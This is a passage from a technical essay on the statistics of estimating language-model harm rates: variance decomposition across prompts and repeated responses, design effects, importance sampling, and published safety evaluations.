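$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{one label}) = p(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{average of } k \text{ labels}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}.$$

For a prompt with a harm rate of 20%, the standard deviation of one label is 0.4. The standard deviation of the average is 0.04 with 100 responses and 0.004 with 10,000. Repetition does not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty about a single response. Someone who knew the rate would find response 10,001 exactly as hard to predict as the first.

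*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* distinguishes the source of an uncertainty from its nature. If the target quantity is $p(x)$, the sampling error in the average comes from random draws but is epistemic by nature, because more responses shrink it. If the target is the next response, the variance $p(1-p)$ is aleatoric, and repeated sampling will not reduce it.

### More data of the wrong kind

Even once the target quantity is named, whether uncertainty about it can be reduced depends on which data the evaluator can collect. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. There are two kinds of input and one hidden fact, which is equally likely to be true or false. Labels for the first kind are fair coin tosses regardless of the fact, while labels for the second kind reveal it. If all the training data are of the first kind, a learner asked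 about the second kind starts with one bit of uncertainty and still has one bit after a billion examples, although a single example of the second kind would remove it.

The hidden fact could be whether a model's safety training covered a particular language. Suppose the model refuses every harmful request in that language if the training covered it and answers every one if it didn't, but behaves the same in English either way. An evaluator who tests only in English will never learn whether the language was covered, however many responses she labels. Her uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the mutual-information measure, but not epistemic at all by the textbook definition, which says that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more data. Young concludes that the measure and the definition contradict each other, and proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data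 would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

A defender could answer that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. Young responds that this concedes the point, since reducibility then depends on which data the analyst may gather. That seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it leaves intact the underlying idea that someone who knew the hidden fact would have no uncertainty. The practical warning matters more for evaluators. Young also shows that a small overlap between the two kinds of data helps only slowly, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the overlap. If one prompt in 10,000 is in the neglected language, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none.

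Young gives another example in which new evidence moves uncertainty from one category to the other. Suppose two independent fair coins are hidden and we want to predict the second. Knowing the first would not help, so all the uncertainty about the second is aleatoric relative to the first. Then someone reveals that the two coins match. The second coin still has one bit of uncertainty, but knowing the first would now determine it, so the whole bit has become epistemic. This is a pure case of the kind of transformation that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had in mind.

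### Rival definitions and correlated estimates

Kirchhof and colleagues also object that researchers measure epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. Suppose a learner has narrowed an unknown rate $\theta$ down to two possibilities, 0 and 1, and gives each a probability of one half. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the possible models say it is at its maximum here, because the two models disagree about every outcome. Those who define it by how many models remain possible say it is close to zero, because only two are left. A third group measures it by how much training data lies near the input, which the example does not specify.

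The variance of the rate is 0.25 for this split belief and about 0.083 for a flat one, and the mutual information is 1 bit against 0.28. By both measures, the split belief is more uncertain, yet one label would settle it completely, while the flat belief needs hundreds of labels to become narrow. An evaluator worried about being wrong on the next response has reason to prefer these disagreement measures. If she is worried about how much testing lies ahead, counting the remaining possibilities suits her better, so I would not call either way of ranking the two beliefs a mistake.

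Researchers also define aleatoric uncertainty in different ways. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error will remain no matter how much data she collects. Kirchhof and colleagues note that some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no straight line could avoid it, while others count it as epistemic because fitting a curve could avoid it.

The post reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists put the same items in the same order.) The two kinds of estimate were about equally good at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposedly an epistemic task, and equally good at predicting where human annotators disagreed. Kirchhof and colleagues take this to mean that the two estimates capture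 the same thing in practice.

A high correlation can arise even when the estimates are working properly. Suppose an evaluator starts from a flat prior for each prompt and labels 20 responses to each. By the beta formulas in the previous section, each prompt's aleatoric term is then exactly 22 times its epistemic term, so the rank correlation across prompts is 1. The two terms still mean different things, because if she labels another 200 responses to each prompt, the epistemic terms will fall roughly tenfold, while the aleatoric terms will stay about the same on average, though each will tend to get closer to its true value. But when every prompt has the same number of labels, she cannot use the two terms to distinguish prompts with unpredictable responses from prompts she knows too little about.

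Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best possible strategies for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing new training examples differ from the usual epistemic scores. How well a method does at these tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether it measures epistemic uncertainty.

### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, want to replace the dichotomy. They think that researchers have asked two words to cover too many quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and a model's own guess at either. Their alternative starts from a decision. Someone must choose an action $a$ without knowing some fact $z$, and a loss function $\ell(a,z)$ gives the cost of each combination. Her uncertainty is the loss she expects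 from the best action available:

$$U = \min_a E[\ell(a,z)]$$

As in the previous section, $U$ is the variance under squared error and the entropy under log-loss. On this view, two people with the same beliefs can properly use different measures if they face different decisions.

The counterpart of epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which $U$ should fall, on average, after $k$ new observations gathered in a stated way:

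$$\text{expected reduction} = U_{\text{now}} - E[U_{\text{after } k \text{ observations}}]$$

Letting $k$ grow without limit splits uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but the split depends on how the observations are gathered, as Young also argues. Bickford Smith and colleagues advise against dwelling on this limit because nobody has infinite data. They consider it more useful to look at how much a realistic number of observations would reduce uncertainty.

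For a harm rate with a beta belief and squared error, the expected reduction has a simple form. With $s$ as the total evidence, as before, $k$ new labels reduce the expected variance by

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,\frac{k}{s+k}.$$

The formula is the same whether $z$ is the harm rate or the label of a later response, but the starting uncertainty differs. For the evaluator with 98 harmless labels, $s$ is 100. Another 100 labels should halve her uncertainty about the rate, from a variance of about 0.000098 to 0.000049. Her uncertainty about a later response would fall only from 0.0099 to about 0.00985. With unlimited labels, her uncertainty about the rate would disappear, but 99% of her uncertainty about the response would remain.

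*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri et al., 2026) builds on this proposal but keeps the two old terms. It argues that researchers should derive measures of uncertainty rather than define them first and defend them with axioms. Once an analyst chooses a loss function and specifies what is random in her problem, the aleatoric and epistemic terms follow by algebra. On this view, the differences between entropy and variance in the previous section are not contradictions. The same quantity can also play different roles. Disagreement between models, for example, can be epistemic or aleatoric depending on which models are in use, and it can be an advantage when an analyst combines models whose errors differ.

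Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to whether a model deserves trust, because beliefs can be confident and wrong. Alamri and colleagues respond with the third term from the previous section, the distance between belief and truth, which an evaluator cannot compute.

The proposal by Alamri and colleagues is narrower in scope because it assumes a strictly proper loss, meaning one for which the only way to minimize expected loss is to state your exact beliefs. A choice between releasing a model and holding it back does not meet this condition, because many different beliefs lead to the same action. An evaluator estimating a rate can use either framework. For a yes-or-no decision, the formulation of Bickford Smith and colleagues fits better, and a later section uses it to calculate the value of further tests.

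### Why the distinction may be worth keeping

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede much to the critics, including that a change of setting can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. They use "setting" to mean the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the candidate models and the process that generates the data. They think the distinction is clear enough to use once these are fixed.

They want it for two reasons. A decision-maker can often wait or decline to decide, and she can also act specifically to reduce her uncertainty. In both cases, it matters whether there is anything left to learn.

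I think this defence survives the criticism, because it requires only that the evaluator fix her setting before she applies the labels. It does not require that current methods measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty well, which Waegeman himself doubts. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) say that separating the sources of uncertainty is essential for trustworthy machine learning, but argue that the standard methods for estimating the epistemic part are fundamentally incomplete.

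### What changes when a prompt can be repeated

Most of this literature concerns predictors trained on a single observation of each input. An image classifier, for example, typically learns from one label per picture, which does not directly show whether a second annotator would have labelled that picture differently. The classifier must infer the noise from other pictures, using the same fitted model that supplies its epistemic estimate, which helps explain why the two estimates become entangled.

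Estimates of epistemic uncertainty also have problems. Many systems make them by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young proves that under one kind of training, this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. Under another kind, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting values, scaled by a setting the programmer chose.

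An evaluator of a language model can avoid both problems by sending the same prompt repeatedly. If 10,000 responses with fresh seeds include 2,000 harmful ones, the per-prompt harm rate is close to 20% and the variance of a label is close to 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.0024. She can measure the aleatoric term this way without an ensemble or a theory of the model's internals, and she can calculate the epistemic term from the number of responses. The objection that nobody can estimate the two parts separately is therefore much weaker for a single prompt at fixed settings, provided that the judge is reliable.

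Repeating a prompt is less informative about rare harms. If none of the 10,000 responses is harmful, rates above about 0.03% are implausible, but a rate just below that would still produce nearly 300 harmful responses if users sent the prompt a million times. Repeating a prompt also provides no information about prompts outside the test, so Young's warning applies fully to language models.

The measurement also assumes that the model stays the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what happens to an estimate of a coin's bias if someone may swap the coin between tosses. Similarly, a company that hosts a model can update it without telling the evaluator. Her 10,000 responses would then come from the old model, and her uncertainty about the new one would be epistemic again, however narrow her old interval was.

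## Differences between prompts and differences between repeated responses

An evaluator who labels ten responses to each of 100 prompts has 1,000 labels but has seen only 100 prompts. If harm depends almost entirely on the prompt, she knows little more about the average harm rate than if she had labelled one response to each. If every prompt has the same harm rate, her labels estimate the average as precisely as 1,000 labels from 1,000 different prompts. Most tests fall in between. To judge how precise her average is, she has to estimate how much of the variation in her labels comes from differences between prompts and how much from chance in the responses to each one.

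### The error in an average rate

Suppose she draws $N$ prompts at random from her population and labels $K$ responses to each. Let $p_i$ be the per-prompt harm rate of prompt $i$, $r$ the harm rate over the population, and $h_{ik}$ the label of response $k$ to prompt $i$. The law of total variance, which earlier split her uncertainty about the next label, also splits the variance of a label across prompts:

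$$\mathrm{Var}(h_{ik}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between-prompt, } \sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{within-prompt, } \sigma_w^2}$$

The total is $r(1-r)$, as for any label that is 0 or 1.

Now take the average $\bar h_i$ of the $K$ labels for one prompt. Given the prompt, the labels are independent, so chance contributes a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. Across prompts, $\bar h_i$ therefore has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K$. Her estimate $\hat r$ is the mean of $N$ such averages, and because she drew the prompts independently, its variance is

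$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}.$$

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. With unlimited responses, she would know the exact rates for her own $N$ prompts but would still be unsure about the rate in the population, because a different set of $N$ prompts would have had different rates.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this decomposition to language-model evaluations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts on a large scale, calling the between-prompt part data noise and the within-prompt part prediction noise.

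The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{r(1-r)}$$

It is also the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt, hence the name. It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate and 1 if each prompt always draws the same label. Substituting it into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r(1-r)}{NK}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

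The fraction is the variance her estimate would have if all $NK$ labels were independent. The bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which reusing prompts increases that variance. Dividing $NK$ by the bracket gives the number of independent labels that would give an estimate with the same variance.

### How to spend a thousand labels

Take a harm rate of 2% and an intraclass correlation of 0.1. A population in which 17% of prompts draw a harmful response about 12% of the time, and the rest never do, has roughly these values. The between-prompt variance is 0.00196 and the within-prompt variance 0.01764. With 1,000 labels to spend, the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repeats of the test) depends heavily on the design:

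| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error, in percentage points | Worth in independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.44 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.46 | 909 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.61 | 526 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.46 | 92 |

If new prompts are free, one response per prompt is always the best way to estimate the average. Often they are not free. An expert may have to write each prompt and a second expert check it, while another response costs a few cents and a label. Let a new prompt cost $c_p$ and a response with its label $c_r$. A budget $C$ then buys $N = C/(c_p + Kc_r)$ prompts, and the variance is

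$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right)(c_p+Kc_r).$$

Multiplied out, only two of the four terms depend on $K$. One grows in proportion to it and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

(If this is less than 1, she should use 1.) With $\rho = 0.1$ and prompts that cost four times as much as responses, the best $K$ is 6. A budget worth 1,000 responses buys 100 prompts with six responses each, which gives a standard error of 0.70 percentage points, or 200 prompts with one response each, which gives 0.99. With the same budget, three or twelve responses per prompt would give about 0.74, so a rough guess at $\rho$ is good enough.

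Sampling one response per prompt is best for estimating the average harm rate, but it cannot show how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is between repeated responses to the same prompt. Suppose that in one population every prompt has a harm rate of 2%, while in another 2% of prompts always draw a harmful response and the others never do. With one response per prompt, both populations produce independent labels with a 2% chance of harm, so they cannot be distinguished however many labels are collected.

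The two populations call for different remedies, however. In the mixed population, a developer could look for the bad prompts and block them. That wouldn't work in the uniform population, where every prompt is equally risky. A user there who keeps asking after a refusal has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful response in 50 attempts at the same prompt, whereas repeating a prompt in the mixed population doesn't change the result.

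One compromise is to collect two responses to each of 500 prompts, as in the second row of the table. This raises the standard error by only 0.02 points and gives the evaluator some information about both parts of the variance.

### Estimating the two parts

With at least two responses per prompt, she can estimate both parts from the prompt averages:

$$\hat\sigma_w^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{K}{K-1}\,\bar h_i(1-\bar h_i)$$

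$$\hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N(\bar h_i-\hat r)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{K}$$

The factor $K/(K-1)$ corrects for the labels lying closer to their own average than to the true rate. The subtraction in the second line corrects for the differences between prompt averages that would arise by chance even if all the true rates were the same. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their averages over many repeats of the test would approach the true values. With $K=1$, the first estimator is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero.

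Wang tested the subtraction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers available per model. The test drew five of these answers per problem. Without the subtraction, the estimated data variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, even in resampled sets of 2,000 problems. Adding problems does not reduce this error, because the same bias is present in each one.

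The estimate of between-prompt variance can be negative, even though a variance cannot. Suppose 100 prompts with ten responses each produce 20 harmful responses, all on different prompts. The prompt averages have a variance of 0.0016, which is less than the formula's estimate of 0.0020 for the variance due to chance, so the between-prompt estimate is about −0.0004. This can happen without any mistake. If every prompt had the same rate, 20 harmful responses would fall on 20 different prompts about 16% of the time. An evaluator may report zero instead, but doing so whenever the estimate is negative makes her estimates too high on average.

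If the 20 harmful responses instead fall on five prompts, four on each, the harm rate is still 2%, but the between-prompt estimate is 0.0063, the within-prompt estimate is 0.0133 and the intraclass correlation is about 0.32.

She can get a valid standard error for the population rate without separating the parts at all, by treating the 100 prompt averages as her data and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{100}$. The result is 0.40 points when the harmful responses are spread out and 0.88 when they are bunched. Treating the 1,000 labels as independent gives 0.44 in both cases, half of what it should be in the second. (With so few harmful responses all these estimates are shaky, as the next section shows.)

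### These prompts, or all prompts like them

So far the target has been the harm rate over a population of prompts. Sometimes an evaluator only wants the rate on a fixed set of prompts, for instance to check whether an update changed a model's behaviour on a standard set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the American standards agency NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes these two targets. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

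The same two targets exist for harm. The estimate is the same number for both, the plain average of the labels, but the variance is not:

$$\text{fixed set: } \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK} \qquad\qquad \text{wider population: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

For a fixed set of prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error, so only the within-prompt term remains, with $\sigma_w^2$ now the average over the prompts in the set. In the example with 1,000 labels, the standard error for a fixed set is typically about 0.42 points in every row of the table. Ten prompts with 100 responses each therefore give about the same standard error as 1,000 prompts with one response each, but it applies only to the harm rate on those ten prompts.

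Published evaluations usually divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It adds that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

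Keller and colleagues also try a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that the log-odds of each question's rate vary around a common value according to a bell curve:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\tau^2)$$

The analyst fits $\mu$ and $\tau$ to all the data at once. This requires stronger assumptions than taking plain averages, but in tests of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks it often gave narrower intervals.

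The fitted model also separates variance between prompts from variance between repeated responses to the same prompt, which can reveal differences between tasks with similar average scores. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. Two sets of harmful prompts with equal harm rates could differ in the same way.

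Wang calls the variance between questions irreducible. This is right in the sense that repeating the same questions cannot reduce the error it causes, but adding new prompts does, since that error is $\sigma_b^2/N$. For an evaluator estimating the population rate, the errors from sampling a finite number of prompts and responses are both epistemic. For someone predicting the response to the next random prompt, both variances are aleatoric, since knowing $r$ exactly would remove neither.

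A harm rate's target needs to be stated, as a published example shows. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) collected one response from Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, to each of 1,200 prompts from the public safety benchmark AILuminate. An automated judge labelled 39 responses unsafe, a rate of 3.25%. Latif and colleagues use the Wilson interval for such rates, a standard alternative to Clopper-Pearson, which here gives a range of about 2.4% to 4.4%. If the target is a population from which the 1,200 prompts are a random sample, the interval covers both variance terms combined. If the target is these 1,200 prompts, the interval is too wide, by an amount that cannot be estimated from one response per prompt.

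Some evaluators make the opposite mistake. They run a whole test several times on the same prompts and report the standard deviation of the results, which includes only the within-prompt term. Wang criticizes the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on this kind of noise.

Comparing whole runs is also an inefficient way to measure the within-prompt term. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each and a 50% success rate, the estimate from the five run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level results. A similar calculation for harms with a uniform rate of 2% gives a ratio of only about 6, which is still a good reason to keep the individual labels.

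### How much prompts differ in practice

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many evaluations. When two models answered the same questions, the difference between their scores typically contained more prediction noise than data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same.

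It would be easy to conclude that differences between prompts matter little. But these results concern pairs of models, and pairing removes most of the differences between prompts. If both models find the same questions hard, the difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_A-\hat r_B) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar h_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar h_A,\bar h_B)\right]$$

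On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same problems. If she compares the models problem by problem and also averages over repeated answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

For a single model, by contrast, Wang found that accuracy on individual questions roughly follows a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's average accuracy. These parameters add up to 1, so by the earlier formula for the variance of a beta distribution, the intraclass correlation is one half. Better models tended to have more extreme distributions, with accuracy near 0% or 100% on most questions, which would raise the intraclass correlation above one half.

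All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the findings apply to other evaluations. If harm labels had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design with 100 prompts and ten responses to each would have a standard error of 1.04 points instead of 0.61.

The 10,000-response experiment by Angell and colleagues gives the best view of how widely per-prompt harm rates can range. Besides Llama-3.1-8B, whose results appeared earlier, it covered four other models:

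| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends on the number of attempts, because a query with rate $p$ produces at least one harmful response in $K$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With 10,000 attempts, a query with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. Queries that never produced a harmful response probably have rates below three in 10,000, while others produced one on the first attempt, so the rates must span several orders of magnitude.

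Most of the range in harm rates between prompts hardly affects the standard error. Rates of one in a thousand and one in ten million differ by a factor of 10,000, but their squared difference is only about one in a million. The between-prompt variance therefore comes mainly from the few prompts with high rates. Someone estimating the average can neglect the other prompts, but those prompts matter if users might try the same request thousands of times.

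### Rewording

Small changes in wording can move a rate across much of this range. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one query, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The 28% figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

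Rewordings add a third level to the variance. With $Q$ requests, $W$ wordings of each and $K$ responses to each wording,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{request}}^2}{Q}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{QW}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{QWK}.$$

The 309 queries, with 25 rewordings each, make 7,725 prompts. Rewordings of the same query resemble each other, so if an analyst treats the prompts as 7,725 independent draws from a population of requests, her interval will be too narrow. The same thing happens, for the same reason, when she treats repeated responses as independent. Wang credits Miller with a correction for clustered questions that addresses this problem, but Wang's own analysis does not include it.

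Angell and colleagues also used the rewordings to forecast the highest rate among new prompts. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of prompts have rates of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 prompts, and the forecasts agreed well with the other 70%. But they seem to have divided the prompts at random, which would put versions of most requests in both sets. Forecasting rates for entirely new requests is probably harder.

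Deliberate changes to prompt style have larger effects on the average. Latif and colleagues rewrote the prompts of another public benchmark, SORRY-Bench, in 20 styles, including translations and forms of persuasion. According to the benchmark's own judge, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 complied with harmful requests rose from 23.2% to 58.5% in the worst style. For the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 13.1% to 91.5%. Neither variance term for the original prompts covers this change, because the rewritten prompts are a different population.

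### Sampling where harm is more common

For a prompt with a harm rate of one in 10,000, sampling responses repeatedly from the model is an inefficient way to estimate that rate. Ten thousand responses would contain one harmful response on average, and often none. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harm more often, then reweight each response to correct for the alteration.

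Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to the prompt, $Q(y)$ the probability that the altered one does, and $h(y)$ the harm label. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(y)$ leaves the rate unchanged:

$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The last expression is an average over responses from the altered model, so the evaluator can estimate it by sampling $K$ of them:

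$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{P(y_k)}{Q(y_k)}\,h(y_k)$$

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response with probability 0.0001, the altered model gives it with probability 0.5, and no other response is harmful. Each harmful draw from the altered model then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws will be harmful, and the estimate will be near 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. An estimate from 500 draws from the original model would have a standard error more than four times the rate itself, and 95% of the time those draws would include no harmful response.

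Real models have countless harmful responses with unequal probabilities, so the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that they matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and an altered model that can produce every harmful response the original can. If the altered model rarely produces one of the original's more likely harmful responses, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

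Importance sampling reduces only the within-prompt part of the error. In the example with 100 prompts and ten responses each, removing that part entirely would lower the standard error from 0.61 to 0.44 points, and lowering it further would require more prompts.

### A safety test with eight responses per prompt

Latif and colleagues also tested repeated responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small open model trained for reasoning, and from three versions they had retrained for safety. Each model answered each of 200 harmful prompts eight times at temperature 0.6, which gave 1,600 labels per model. The original produced 247 unsafe responses, a harm rate of 15.4%, and the best retrained version produced 159, or 9.9%.

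The study's intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeats of a test by resampling its data. Each of the 5,000 resamples contained 200 prompts drawn with replacement from the original 200, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. The rates were recomputed for each resample, and the intervals span the middle 95% of the results. Each drawn prompt kept all eight responses from every model, so the intervals cover both variance terms and preserve the pairing between models.

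The interval for the 5.5-point improvement runs from 3.5 to 7.6, which implies a standard error of about 1.05 points. Treating all the labels as independent and ignoring the pairing would have given about 1.17. The two simplifications nearly offset each other in this case, because reusing prompts raises the error and pairing lowers it. A single model's rate has no pairing to lower the error, so with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the independence formula would understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.1.

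Half of the 200 prompts came from AILuminate, where the original model's rate was 8.3%, and half from SORRY-Bench, where it was 22.6%. The gap between the two benchmarks alone accounts for about 4% of the total variance, so the intraclass correlation is probably at least 0.04. Each benchmark's share of the prompts varied between bootstrap resamples, although the test had fixed it at half, so the intervals are slightly too wide for a population defined as an even mixture of the two.

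Latif and colleagues chose eight responses per prompt after single responses gave inconsistent results. They had run the same four models twice on the 200 prompts with greedy decoding. One retrained version's harm rate was 3.0 points above the original's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. The prompts were the same, so differences between prompts cannot explain the change. The judge was not the main cause either, since it gave nearly 99% of saved responses the same label in all five gradings. (Consistent labels can still be wrong; a later section deals with judges.) At most one response in 100 was identical in the two runs. Latif and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding of the kind described in the previous section.

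Even so, a swing of 8.5 points is rather large. If responses were independent given the prompt, the change from one run to the next would have a standard deviation of at most about 4 points. Chance could produce a swing more than twice that size, but something may also have shifted many responses in one run together. The two-level formula assumes no such shift, and repeating a prompt eight times within a single run would not reveal one.

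### Pooling repeated trials

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows its method from electronics testing, where engineers run components hard to make faults appear sooner. The method sends the same prompts to a model many times and treats each response as an independent trial with some probability of failure. In the main comparison, each model answered 90 prompts 100 times at temperature 0. When only responses that the judge labelled harmful counted as failures, the failure rate was 5.4% for Gemma 3N E4B and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, although the two models had scored almost equally on a conventional test with three responses per prompt.

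Broadwater warns that intervals based on independence may be too optimistic if, for example, the state of the server links one response to another. A more basic link is that 100 responses share each prompt. Responses to a single prompt may well be independent of each other once its rate is given, but they are not independent draws from the population of prompts. An analyst who pools all $NK$ labels and uses $r(1-r)/(NK)$ as the variance gets the wrong answer for both of NIST's targets:

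$$\text{fixed set: } (1-\rho)\,\frac{r(1-r)}{NK} \qquad\qquad \text{wider population: } \bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]\,\frac{r(1-r)}{NK}$$

The pooled formula is too large for the fixed set and, with repeated responses, too small for the population. The second error is much the more serious. For Gemma's 9,000 labels, the pooled standard error is 0.24 percentage points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 the correct figure for the population would be 0.78 points, and with 0.5 it would be 1.7, so that the 9,000 labels would be worth about 180 independent ones. (Broadwater avoids the problem in one analysis, a comparison of temperatures, by bootstrapping over prompts.)

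Pooling also hides how often each prompt produces harmful responses, which repetition was meant to measure. A count of 482 harmful responses in 9,000 could mean that five prompts produce them nearly every time or that all 90 do so about one time in twenty. Both cases give the same pooled rate, but Broadwater's data can distinguish them because they include 100 labels for each prompt.

The estimates in Broadwater's tests settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, and Broadwater suggests stopping at that point. The two-level formula explains why. With 90 prompts, Gemma's harm rate and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error for the population is 0.90 percentage points with 20 responses per prompt and 0.78 with 100, and more responses cannot bring it below 0.75. A steady estimate therefore means the evaluator knows the average for her 90 prompts fairly well. She would learn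 more about the population by spending the rest of her budget on new prompts.

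## What a small number of labels can and cannot separate

As the previous section showed, an evaluator who samples one response per prompt learns nothing about how harm is distributed among the prompts. If she samples a few per prompt, she can learn something about the distribution, though less than one might expect, and she must assume the rest.

### Two models with a 5% harm rate

The uniform and mixed populations from the previous section could describe two models that each have a harm rate of 5%. The uniform model has a 5% chance of responding harmfully to every prompt. The mixed model always responds harmfully to 5% of prompts and never to the others.

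If the evaluator labels one response to each of $N$ prompts, any sequence with $h$ harmful labels has probability $0.05^h \times 0.95^{N-h}$ under both models, so the labels cannot change the evaluator's odds of one model over the other.

A second response to each prompt changes this:

| Two responses to one prompt | Uniform model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmless | 90.25% | 95% |
| One harmful, one harmless | 9.5% | 0% |
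| Both harmful | 0.25% | 5% |

With two labels on each of 100 prompts, the chance that no prompt is labeled harmful twice is $0.9975^{100}$, or 77.9%, under the uniform model and $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, under the mixed model. A single prompt with one label of each kind rules out the mixed model, and the uniform model would produce 9.5 such prompts on average. These 200 labels are therefore almost always enough to distinguish the two models, but even a million labels cannot do so if each is on a different prompt.

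A smaller test may not distinguish the two models. With two responses to each of 20 prompts, the chance of seeing no harm is 12.9% under the uniform model ($0.95^{40}$) and 35.8% under the mixed one ($0.95^{20}$). A clean result therefore shifts even odds to nearly three to one in favour of the mixed model. This is weak evidence, and it arises only because harm concentrated in a few prompts is easier to miss.

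### What K responses can reveal

These two models are the extremes, and most real models will lie between them. To see how much of the distribution of per-prompt harm rates an evaluator can recover in general, we can describe it by its moments. The $j$-th moment is the average of $p^j$ over the population of prompts. The first moment is the overall harm rate, and the first two together give the between-prompt variance.

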